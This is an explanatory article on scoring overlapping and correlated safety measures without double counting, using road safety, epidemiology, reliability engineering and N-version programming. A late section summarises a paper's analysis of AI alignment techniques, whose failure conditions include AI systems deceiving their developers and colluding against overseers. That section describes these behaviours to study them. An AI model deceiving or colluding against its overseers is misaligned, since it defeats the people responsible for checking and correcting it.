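# How to score overlapping and nested risk reductions without double counting

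## What it means for risk reductions to overlap or nest

Two safety measures overlap when both would prevent some of the same harm. They nest when one measure prevents only what a broader measure already prevents. People who compare safety measures usually give each one a score, such as accidents avoided or lives saved in a year. Adding up the scores of overlapping measures leads to double counting, because some of the same accidents or lives are included twice. Road engineers, epidemiologists, charity evaluators and decision analysts have all encountered this problem, mostly without borrowing from one another. Double counting also wastes money. Ollila (2013), in *Portfolio Modeling in Environmental Decision Making*, repeats a warning from the decision analysts Phillips and Bana e Costa that organisations get a worse overall result when they fund their actions one by one.

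### Four measures and a hundred incidents

An invented example helps define the terms. An operator expects 100 incidents next year if it changes nothing. It is considering four measures, A, B, C and D, and knows which of them would be enough to stop each incident.

| Expected incidents | Measures that would stop them |
|---|---|
| 10 | A only |
| 10 | B only |
| 20 | A or B, either one being enough |
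| 10 | A or C, either one being enough |
| 18 | D only |
| 32 | none of the four |

Real operators almost never have such a table, and most of the difficulty in practice comes from having to guess at it.

The 100 incidents are the baseline, the risk expected if the operator adds none of the measures under comparison. A baseline is a forecast that nobody can check once a measure is in place, and it is easy to get wrong. Elvik (2014), in *Problems in determining the optimal use of road safety measures*, discusses the decline in deaths and serious injuries on Norwegian roads from 2000 to 2012. Safer roads produced part of that decline, so a baseline that extended it to 2024 would already include the kind of measure whose benefit the analyst wants to estimate. Other factors could contribute little more. Seat belt use, for example, had already passed 95%. Elvik advises leaving all of these past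 factors out of a cautious baseline.

A measure's stand-alone effect is the reduction it brings when it is the only one added to the baseline. For A this is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40 incidents, for B 30, for C 10 and for D 18, which sum to 98. The joint effect of all four measures is only 68, because 32 incidents, the residual risk, happen even with all four in place. The difference of 30 is overlap, because the sum counts twice the 20 incidents that A and B would each stop and the 10 that A and C would each stop.

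The mistake is easy to miss in the invented case because a total of 98 out of 100 does not look absurd. Sometimes the total is impossible. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, add up the shares of oesophageal cancer deaths that the Global Burden of Disease study for 2017 attributed to smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass index (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%), and get 115.8%. Elvik's Norwegian figures are closer to the invented case, since their total is possible. Against a baseline of 236 road deaths a year, adding the stand-alone effects of the measures he considered gives 164 deaths prevented, while two formulas for the joint effect give 120 and 108. If either formula is about right, the simple sum counts about 44 to 56 deaths too many. Nobody has observed the joint effect, though, and both formulas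 rest on assumptions about how the measures interact.

### What a measure adds to the others

The marginal effect of a measure is the further reduction it brings when stated other measures are already in place. Those measures must be stated because the marginal effect depends on them. For example, B's marginal effect is 10 if A is in place and 30 if only C is. The table below gives each measure's effect alone, its marginal effect in two orders of introduction, and its marginal effect when the other three are already in place.

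| Measure | Alone | Order A, B, C, D | Order C, B, A, D | Added after the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| D | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Sum | 98 | 68 | 68 | 38 |

Both orders give the correct total of 68, though they divide it very differently. The last column adds up to less than 68. With A and B both in place, removing only one would let through none of the 20 incidents that both prevent, so neither score counts them.

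C is nested in A. Once A is in place, C adds nothing, whereas A still prevents 30 more incidents when C is already in place. C is still useful to an operator that cannot afford A, because it prevents 10 incidents on its own. Elvik's example of nesting is intelligent speed adaptation, a system in the car that keeps drivers to the speed limit. If every car has it, he argues, speed cameras and conventional police enforcement are no longer needed. Cameras and police enforcement do not make the system unnecessary, since the police cannot be on all roads at all times.

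A set of measures is additive when its joint effect equals the sum of the stand-alone effects, as with A and D (40 + 18 = 58). It is subadditive when the joint effect is less than the sum, as with A and B, which together stop 50 incidents rather than 70. It is superadditive when the joint effect is greater than the sum. No combination of the four measures is superadditive, because each incident they can stop can be stopped by one measure alone.

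The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, which estimates how many deaths vaccines against ten pathogens prevent in low- and middle-income countries, describes a hypothetical child who would die at three months of Hib meningitis, a bacterial infection. If the child gets only the Hib vaccine, they survive Hib but die of measles at fifteen months. If they get only the measles vaccine, they still die of Hib. Neither vaccine alone saves a life, but the two together save one.

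Double counting still occurs here. The consortium's models treat each pathogen separately and use United Nations population figures for deaths from other causes, which already reflect the other vaccines in use. Each model therefore measures its own vaccine's marginal effect with all the others in place. If a child needs both the Hib and measles vaccines to survive, each model counts one death averted, and the sum is two for a single child. Adding up effects that are each measured last therefore gives too low a total when measures can replace one another (38 instead of 68) and too high a total when they need one another. An analyst who knows only that a total was built from "marginal effects" cannot tell whether it is too high or too low.

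### Inclusion and exclusion

When each incident needs only one measure to stop it, the joint effect follows from a counting rule known as inclusion and exclusion. Write |A| for the number of incidents that A would stop, A ∪ B for the incidents that at least one of the two would stop, and A ∩ B for those that each would stop. For two measures:

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B| = 40 + 30 − 20 = 50

For three measures the rule subtracts every pairwise overlap and then adds back whatever lies in all three:

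|A ∪ B ∪ C| = |A| + |B| + |C| − |A ∩ B| − |A ∩ C| − |B ∩ C| + |A ∩ B ∩ C|

= 40 + 30 + 10 − 20 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 50

Adding C changes nothing because C is nested in A. Replacing C with D gives 40 + 30 + 18 − 20 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 68, the full joint effect.

The final term is zero in both sums, so changing the example helps show what it does. Suppose B could also stop the 10 incidents that A and C can each stop. B's stand-alone effect rises to 40, and all three measures can now stop those 10 incidents. The single terms count them three times, the pairwise terms subtract them three times, and the final term adds them back once: 40 + 40 + 10 − 30 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 50.

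The rule is exact but needs a lot of data. Four measures require up to 15 terms and ten measures up to 1,023, and the overlaps among them have to be known. Without the overlaps, the stand-alone effects leave the joint effect very uncertain. Effects of 40, 30, 10 and 18 are compatible with a joint effect of 40 if everything nests in A, and with 98 if nothing overlaps. *Examples of Applying Multiple CMFs*, from the Texas Department of Transportation's manual, illustrates the same point with three road treatments that reduce crashes by 35%, 20% and 5%. (A CMF, or crash modification factor, is the number by which a treatment multiplies expected crashes, so 0.65 means a 35% reduction.) Counting only the strongest treatment gives a joint reduction of 35%, adding all three gives 60%, and two other rules give 36.8% and 50.6%.

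Measuring the joint effect directly would be better. Gross's (2025) training slides, *Estimating the Combined Effect of Multiple Countermeasures*, treat this as the ideal and list a few pairs of measures for which such a figure exists. For example, shoulder rumble strips combined with a wider shoulder have a factor of 0.61. Such figures are scarce. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects*, a study of road safety programmes, found very little evidence for modelling combined effects and had to rely on a few evaluations of places that had received several measures at once.

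Even a measured joint effect may not show how much two risk reductions overlap. In a worked example from Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023), five people have died after exposure to several risk factors. Removing hepatitis C would have prevented 60% of the deaths, removing smoking would also have prevented 60%, and removing both would have prevented 80%. If each of those four deaths could have been prevented by removing just one factor, then two of them were preventable by removing either, since 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. But if one of the four was preventable only by removing both factors, then the other three were preventable by removing either. Subtracting the joint effect from the sum of the separate effects therefore gives the overlap minus the harm that only the combination prevents. These two amounts can cancel, so a pair of measures may look perfectly additive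 even when both are present.

### Four places where double counting enters

The same prevented harm may be counted more than once across years as well as across measures. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* looks at programmes that give mosquito nets, preventive malaria medicine or vitamin A to the same young children every year or every three years. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had assumed in its models that each round saves different children. If the programmes instead keep saving the same few high-risk children, the number of lives saved could be 80% lower in the worst case. GiveWell's best guess is that its models overstate the number by about 10%, based on what it calls a shallow review of the evidence and on conversations with experts. In *Under five lives saved* (2026), Last Mile Health, which works with community health workers, assumes that the effects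 of its interventions are additive and says that it may count one child several times across years or illnesses.

Dividing credit between organisations is a separate problem from overlap between measures. Suppose two organisations jointly fund measure A and each announces that it has prevented 40 incidents. The figure of 40 is correct and no measures overlap, but a reader who adds the announcements gets 80. An Effective Altruism Forum post considers two charities that protect the same population from malaria, one with bednets and the other with medicine, and warns that misattributed credit can overstate or understate the lives each one saves. The best-known rule for dividing a joint effect into shares that add up to it is the Shapley value, which is a measure's marginal effect averaged over all orders of introduction. Such rules cannot correct a wrong total.

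A score sheet can also include the same objective twice. Suppose the operator scores measures on "incidents prevented" and on "customers spared an incident", and each incident affects exactly one customer. A gets 40 + 40 = 80 points and D gets 18 + 18 = 36. If the sheet has no other objectives, the ranking stays the same because every score doubles. But suppose the operator adds ease of use, on which D earns 30 points and A none. A then wins by 80 to 66, although D would win by 48 to 40 if the duplicate were removed. The incidents are counted correctly under each heading, but using both headings gives them twice the weight the operator intended.

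Evidence can be duplicated too. Suppose an evaluator replays the records of 100 past incidents and finds that A would have stopped 40. A second test, under a different name, replays the same 100 records and finds 40 again. Treating this as 80 successes in 200 independent trials leaves the estimate at 40% but shrinks its standard error from about 4.9 percentage points to 3.5, even though the second test added no information. An evaluator who adds the two test scores also counts the same finding twice in A's favor.

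### Percentages of what?

If B comes first, it reduces incidents by 30%, from 100 to 70. If A comes first and leaves 60 incidents, B stops 10 more, which is 10% of the original 100 but 16.7% of the remaining 60. All three percentages are correct, but each is hard to interpret without the total it refers to.

Gross gives an example of a road with nine crashes: three in which a vehicle crosses the median, four in which one runs off the road to the right, and two sideswipes. One treatment cuts the median crashes by 13% and another cuts the run-off-road crashes by 7%. Adding the percentages gives 20%, but the treatments prevent only 0.39 and 0.28 crashes, a total of 0.67 out of nine, or 7.4%. The two reductions don't overlap, so the error comes only from adding a percentage of three crashes to a percentage of four.

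A less visible version occurs in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, a paper on shift work. One exposure affects 20% of the population and doubles the risk of cancer, another affects 30% and triples it, and nobody has both. The standard formula attributes 16.7% of cancers to the first exposure and 37.5% to the second, 54.2% in all, while the two together account for about 44%. The paper presents this as proof that attributable fractions don't add up even when exposures never coincide. The fractions as calculated don't, because the formula divides them by different totals. If the risk in an unexposed population is 1, the first exposure adds 0.2 and the second adds 0.6. The formula divides 0.2 by 1.2, which leaves out the risk added by the second exposure, and 0.6 by 1.6, which leaves out the risk added by the first. Dividing both by the actual total of 1.8 gives 11.1% and 33.3%, which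 add up to the joint 44.4%.

Risk reductions need a common total before they can be added, but a common total is not sufficient. The vaccine consortium cites estimates that, of the same coronary artery disease cases in the United States, high blood pressure accounts for 25% and smoking for 22%. Eliminating both would prevent less than 47% of cases, because some smokers also have high blood pressure and could develop the disease from either. *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* states that fractions attributable to different risk factors can generally not be summed. Epidemiologists disagree about whether a sum above 100% is a fault, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. Those who accept such sums point out that several factors can contribute to one case. This seems right as a description of causes, but such a sum cannot be a forecast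 of what a programme would prevent, because no programme can prevent more than 100% of cases.

### When adding is correct

Stand-alone effects can be added when the measures prevent disjoint harm, meaning that no incident appears on two lists and none requires two measures together to prevent it. D's 18 incidents can be added to the total for any combination of the others. TxDOT's *Additive Effects Method* sets this condition for its rule and notes that the sum may otherwise exceed a 100% reduction. Gross applies the test to the crashes that each treatment targets, and asks his audience to judge whether lighting on a major road and warning signs on an intersecting minor road would address the same crashes. When the overlap is complete, he counts only the stronger treatment.

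Disjoint harm is a natural assumption when each measure deals with its own hazard. Keisler and Linkov (2011), in *Managing a portfolio of risks*, simulate 25 dams and levees, each with one repair that removes that structure's risk entirely. They score a repair by the expected loss it averts, which is the probability of failure times the damage, so that incidents of different severity can be compared on one scale. Two of the repairs avert 9.65 and 5.43 units, and together they avert 15.08. This sum is correct even if both dams tend to fail in the same storm, provided the damage from both failures equals the damage from each added together. (Dependence does matter between two safeguards against the same accident, because the accident happens only if both fail.) The sum is no longer correct if the collapse of an upstream dam can bring down the one below it, because repairing either dam would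 then prevent some of the same flooding downstream.

Overlapping measures can also be added if each effect is marginal to the ones before it, as in the two middle columns of the table (40 + 10 + 0 + 18 = 68). A British study, *The fraction of cancer attributable to modifiable risk factors*, applied this idea to cancers in 2015. It took the first factor's percentage of all cases, then the second factor's percentage of the cases still unexplained, and so on. This counts no case twice, and the order of the factors doesn't change the total. But the study had only one percentage for each factor, so it had to assume that the same percentage applied to the remaining cases. In the four-measure example, that assumption would credit B with 30% of the 60 incidents that remain after A, or 18, although B actually stops 10 of them.

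## Several safeguards against the same accident

Some accidents happen only if several safeguards fail at once. Suppose a storage tank would overflow 100 times next year without protection. An automatic shut-off valve and an alarm that calls an operator can each prevent an overflow, and each fails one time in ten. Either one alone would prevent 90 overflows, so adding their effects gives an impossible 180.

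The usual remedy is to multiply the failure probabilities:

P(all fail) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

For the tank this is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. One overflow remains, and the joint effect is 99.

The rule requires the failures to be independent, meaning that the valve is just as likely to fail whether or not the alarm has failed. Independent safeguards still overlap a great deal. In 81 of the 100 overflows, either one alone would be enough. The valve would stop 90 overflows on its own, but adding it when the alarm is already in place stops only 9 more.

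Multiplying failure probabilities can make many mediocre safeguards look very strong. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails one time in 100 with ten that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if each fails exactly when the others do. In the second case, the single safeguard is the better choice.

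### How correlation changes the answer

Most real pairs of safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. For two safeguards there is an exact formula. Score each safeguard 1 on an occasion when it fails and 0 when it works. The average score is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both fail minus p1p2, and the correlation r is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Rearranging gives:

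P(both fail) = p1p2 + r√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

The table applies it to the tank.

| Correlation r | Probability that both fail | Overflows left out of 100 | Marginal effect of the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, the valve fails 10% of the time overall but 55% of the time when the alarm has failed. It still roughly halves the number of overflows, so correlation reduces the value of a second safeguard without necessarily eliminating it.

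If nobody knows r, the two failure probabilities alone give only these bounds:

max(0, p1 + p2 − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p1, p2)

For the tank, the probability that both safeguards fail is between 0 and 0.1. The upper bound is the failure probability of the better safeguard. With more than two safeguards, it is still the failure probability of the best one. An analyst who knows nothing about how the failures depend on each other can therefore claim only the risk reduction from the best single safeguard.

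r can mislead when the safeguards differ in quality. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that r cannot reach 1 unless the two failure probabilities are equal. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 1% of the time, the largest possible r is about 0.30, which occurs when every failure of the better safeguard coincides with a failure of the worse one. The worse safeguard then adds nothing, even though a correlation of 0.30 seems mild. They also note that the formula assumes both safeguards face the same input. If the first changes what reaches the second, a failure rate measured separately for the second may no longer apply.

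A given correlation between failures throws off the multiplied estimate proportionally more when the safeguards are good. If two safeguards each fail one time in 1,000, multiplication gives one joint failure in a million. A correlation of only 0.1 raises this to about 101 in a million. People with excellent safeguards are the most tempted to rely on multiplication, but their estimates will be the furthest off, in proportion, if the failures are even slightly dependent.

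### Common causes

Failures can be correlated because one event disables several safeguards. The alarm and the valve may share a power supply, or the same technician may have calibrated both sensors wrongly. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all the safeguards together, and that the remaining failures are independent. For two safeguards with the same failure probability p:

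P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and independent failures contribute 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would give 0.0001. The correlation r is also about 0.1 here, so β is roughly equal to r when failures are rare.

Adding a third identical safeguard lowers the joint failure probability only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, because the same common cause can disable all three. Keeping two safeguards and halving β to 0.05 lowers it to 0.00059. A separate power supply may therefore reduce risk more than another valve for the same money. The model's weakness is that engineers often have to choose β by judgement, because joint failures are too rare to count. The simple version also assumes that a common cause disables every safeguard, although a real one may disable only two out of three.

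Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component, because some situations are hard for all of them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model of this that the software researchers Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985. Each safeguard has a failure probability that varies from one situation to the next. Within any one situation the failures are independent, but over all situations:

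P(both fail) = (average of p1) × (average of p2) + covariance of p1 and p2

Suppose two inspectors each miss 5% of defects in the 90% of cases that are easy and 55% in the 10% that are hard. Each misses 10% on average. Together they miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of defects, more than three times the 1% obtained by multiplying their average miss rates. The gap arises because both inspectors do worse on the same hard cases, even if they never communicate.

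The covariance can also be negative. Suppose half of the cases are hard for one inspector and easy for the other, the remaining half are the reverse, and each inspector misses 18% of their hard cases and 2% of their easy ones. Each again misses 10% overall, but both miss the same case only 0.36% of the time. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately different methods can in principle do better than independent ones. He concludes that independence is a property of a pair of safeguards and cannot be certified for either one alone. For example, a human reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of that machine.

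### Multiplying percentages in the four-measure example

Analysts use the same multiplication when they know only the percentage by which each measure reduces harm, as in the British cancer study. In the four-measure example, A lets through 60% of the incidents, B 70%, C 90% and D 82%. Multiplying these gives 31%, so the four measures together should stop 69 incidents. The true figure is 68, but multiplying is much less accurate for smaller sets of measures.

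| Measures | Incidents actually stopped | Multiplicative rule | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| A and C | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| A and D | 58 | 51 | 58 |
| B and D | 48 | 43 | 48 |
| A, B and C | 50 | 62 | 80 |
| All four | 68 | 69 | 98 |

For A and B, the rule makes the error described earlier, crediting B with 18 incidents after A instead of 10. For A and D, it understates the joint effect by about 7 incidents, because it counts 40% of D's 18 incidents as ones A also stops, when the two have no incidents in common. With all four measures in place, the errors nearly cancel.

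An operator who tested the rule only on the complete set would trust it, and might then use it to choose two measures. The rule gives A and B a score of 58 and A and D a score of 51, but the true values are 50 and 58, so it ranks the pairs in the wrong order. Multiplication is also not a cautious compromise between adding and ignoring overlap, because it underestimates the combined effect of measures that deal with separate causes of loss, whose effects add, and overestimates the combined effect of measures that overlap more than they would by chance.

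### Combining road safety measures

Road safety researchers routinely combine the effects of measures by multiplying their residuals, a method called the common residuals model. A residual is the share of accidents that remains after a measure, so a measure that prevents 30% has a residual of 0.7. The model assumes that each measure keeps its percentage effect when others are present. Elvik's alternative, the dominant common residuals model, assumes that the most effective measure weakens the rest. It raises the product of the residuals to a power equal to the smallest residual, which brings the result closer to 1 and reduces the estimated effect.

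In *Explaining the decline in fatal and serious injuries in Norway 2000-2019*, Elvik and Høye (2022) work through a case with residuals of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They also give an even more conservative version that uses the product of the two smallest residuals as the power.

| Rule | Calculation | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Common residuals | 1 − 0.504 | 49.6% |
| Dominant common residuals | 1 − 0.504^0.7 | 38.1% |
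| Double dominant common residuals | 1 − 0.504^0.56 | 31.9% |

The simple sum would be 60%, and the strongest measure alone gives 30%. Under the double dominant rule the two weaker measures together add less than two percentage points. (The common and dominant rules also produce the 50.6% and 36.8% in the Texas example of three road treatments.)

The powers are a convenient way to weaken an estimate and do not come from a model of how accidents happen. As a result, both rules can give a smaller set of measures a lower reduction than its strongest measure achieves alone. If only the measures with residuals of 0.8 and 0.7 are in place, the double dominant rule gives a reduction of 27.7%, although the stronger measure alone achieves 30%. The dominant rule also falls below 30% when the second measure is weak, giving 24.8% for residuals of 0.7 and 0.95. Measures can interfere with each other,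 but these calculations provide no evidence that they do. A user of either rule should at least check that the result is no lower than the reduction from the strongest measure alone.

The data do little to settle which rule is best. *An exploratory analysis of models for estimating the combined effects* found its few evaluations consistent with both the common and the dominant model. The two can differ by more than ten percentage points, as in the worked case, so this is weak support for either. The clearest evidence for the dominant model came from a safety programme in Victoria, Australia, between 1990 and 1996, where measures seemed to have weaker effects when combined. However, one programme is not enough to determine how far to reduce estimates elsewhere.

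Elvik and Høye applied the rules to Norwegian roads, where the number of people killed or seriously injured fell by 54.1% from 2000 to 2019. For each factor, they estimated how many casualties there would have been without it. In 2010, for example, the trend line gave 982 casualties, and they estimated 1,059 without highway safety treatments, so the residual was 982/1,059 = 0.927. They then multiplied the residuals of all the factors, from safer cars to bicycle helmets, and used the dominant model to present the contributions. Together, the factors accounted for 59% of the decline.

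They describe their estimates as educated guesses at best, because nobody can run the same twenty years again without one of the factors. This problem is especially serious for the choice of rule, because a missing factor, a wrong residual and a wrong assumption about overlap would each change the unexplained share of the decline, and nobody can tell from the national totals which one is responsible.

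### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

With software, researchers can test this more directly by running many programs on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately. The versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. With three versions, the system fails when at least two fail on the same input, so it achieves its promised reliability only if joint failures are rare.

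Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of an anti-missile program that reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases.

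Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The researchers used each version's failure rate to calculate the probability, if failures were independent, that no version fails on a given input (P0) and that exactly one does (P1). The probability that two or more fail together is then 1 − P0 − P1. Over a million inputs this comes to 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The gap between the expected and observed counts was about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

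Their counts for individual pairs include a case of complete nesting. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on 936, including all of version 8's. If the two versions' failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59, the highest value that their unequal failure rates allow. If an accident required both programs to fail, version 20 would have added no protection beyond version 8.

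Different students made the same kinds of mistake. Several versions checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking at the angle between them, and more than one programmer remembered 0 degrees but forgot 180. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem were harder than others, as in the model of Eckhardt and Lee. They considered an ambiguous specification an unlikely explanation, because an earlier experiment had exposed the specification's defects.

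The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. The critics argued that the student programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance cases were too few, and that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also done their own testing, and that their versions failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates existed. More importantly, the critics had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, which can happen even when two programs have different faults.

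This side of the argument seems stronger, because a voting system fails when its versions fail together. In a second experiment, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 versions written under a more disciplined process and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. The critics could still be right that a better process reduces the correlation. Neither side had a controlled comparison of two processes on the same problem.

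Voting still reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. The average version failed about 700 times per million inputs, and the average group of three failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. A designer who multiplied the versions' failure rates would therefore have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40, but the system would still have been far more reliable than a typical single program.

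Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. If the target is one failure per billion inputs, a million test inputs will usually produce no failures, whether the true rate meets the target or is a hundred times higher.

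### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and test programs from a description, have made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used these agents to repeat the 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification to 23 language models running in five agent systems and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance cases.

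On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The other 21 failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with 429 joint failures against an expected 115. Changing the programming language or the agent did not remove the problem. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of failing versions, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller, especially when the points lie almost in a line. A less common group of failures involved the specification, which doesn't say how to measure an angle. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic but matters once the program rounds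 its numbers. Knight and Leveson had ruled out ambiguity as a source of the common faults in their own experiment, which used the same specification. The ambiguity may have led to faults only among the agents, or it may also have done so in 1986 without anyone noticing.

Voting in groups of three reduced the students' average failures by about 94%, but the agents' by only 66%, from 387 to 131 per million. This suggests that the agents fail less independently than the students, even though their observed joint failures were only about four times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students. That ratio doesn't reflect the difference because it counts an input once whether two versions fail on it or fifteen.

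Even the 66% needs some care, because one version produced 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48. Without it, the others would average about 173. A vote among three programs can correct for one bad program, but not for a mistake that two of them share. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The rest averaged about 416 failures and none had more than 419, so almost all of them probably failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with agents is useful, which is fair for the average group. But an operator whose group included two programs with the circle mistake would gain almost nothing over using one of them.

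The experiment covers one small program. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve language models, five programming languages and three ways of wording the request. They excluded problems that nearly every model solved or failed, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. Average reliability rose from 0.88 with one version to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five, which were 43% and 44% of the gains that independent failures would have allowed. Changing the wording made almost no difference. Mixing models mattered more, as groups of three versions from one model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups from different models.

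Their benchmark for independence treats every test of a given problem as equally difficult. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects tests that are hard for every model, which switching models would not avoid. Mixing models also does not guarantee a better system, because a group of good, similar programs can beat a more diverse group of weaker ones. Groups of five from a single model reached a reliability of 0.94, against 0.91 for mixed groups, despite making less use of redundancy.

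The same question arises with safeguards around a language model. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a stack of these safeguards and found that combining separate measurements of each layer understated the residual risk.

### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Researchers can count the joint failures of finished programs. They cannot yet do so for methods meant to keep future, more capable AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Dung and Mai therefore compare such alignment techniques by asking under what conditions each might fail. They consider seven conditions:

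- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, for example by accepting a less capable system.
- Capability: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in its development, a system begins to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas.
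- Checking: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a system that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The table gives their ratings of seven techniques.

| Technique | May fail under | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings of answers | capability, deception, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | |
| Training on ratings by another AI | the same five, and collusion | |
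| Weak-to-strong generalisation (a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system) | the same five, and collusion | |
| Debate (two AIs argue before a human judge) | capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, checking, generalisation | cost |
| Representation engineering (finding and changing concepts inside the model) | deception, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI (a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals) | cost | capability, collusion |
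| Iterated amplification (a human splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and their combined work trains a stronger one) | cost, generalisation | |

The three techniques at the top need few extra resources and fit current training methods, but they share almost all their failure conditions. On these ratings, adding AI feedback or weak-to-strong training to human feedback doesn't protect against any condition under which human feedback is likely to fail. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since generalisation is the only condition under which both are rated as likely to fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, though they note that it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

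Dung and Mai based their ratings on argument, and some ratings differ between the table and the text. In the table, deception and collusion are not failure conditions for iterated amplification, but in the text they write that its systems may be prone to both. The text also lists capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table marks it as unclear. Dung and Mai call these two techniques promising because they have the fewest failure conditions, so the discrepancies affect one of the paper's main conclusions. Even in the table, representation engineering has no more failure conditions than iterated amplification. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and say that it covers only a sample of techniques and conditions.

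Two techniques that share a failure condition also may not fail together. A rating means that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under that condition, so two techniques might each fail in a tenth of such cases, but not the same tenth. One likely shared condition could also matter more than five unlikely ones. The ratings are like a list of common causes without the probabilities that the beta-factor model needs, so they are useful for finding possible dependence but can't be used to set a value for r.

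Dung and Mai also argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. The two-safeguard formula shows when this is right. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that fails 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, leaves a 3.8% chance that both fail. Adding one that fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance. The independent safeguard is the better addition as long as it fails less than about 38% of the time.

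## Measures against different causes of the same loss

Unlike the storage tank overflow, which happens only if both safeguards fail, many losses can result from any one of several causes. Suppose that fire and flood each have a 0.5 probability of destroying a warehouse next year, independently of each other. The warehouse survives only if it escapes both, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total risk is 0.75.

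Suppose a warehouse faces independent fire and flood risks of 0.5 each, so its probability of loss is 0.75. Removing either risk alone reduces the probability of loss by 0.25, while removing both reduces it by 0.75. The joint effect is superadditive because it exceeds the sum of the separate reductions, 0.5. The extra 0.25 is the probability that fire and flood would both strike, in which case neither measure alone would save the warehouse.

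### When the difference matters

Write p1 and p2 for the probabilities of the two causes and q for the probability that both occur. If removing one cause has no influence on the other:

Total risk = p1 + p2 − q

Stand-alone effects = p1 − q and p2 − q

Joint effect − sum of stand-alone effects = (p1 + p2 − q) − (p1 + p2 − 2q) = q

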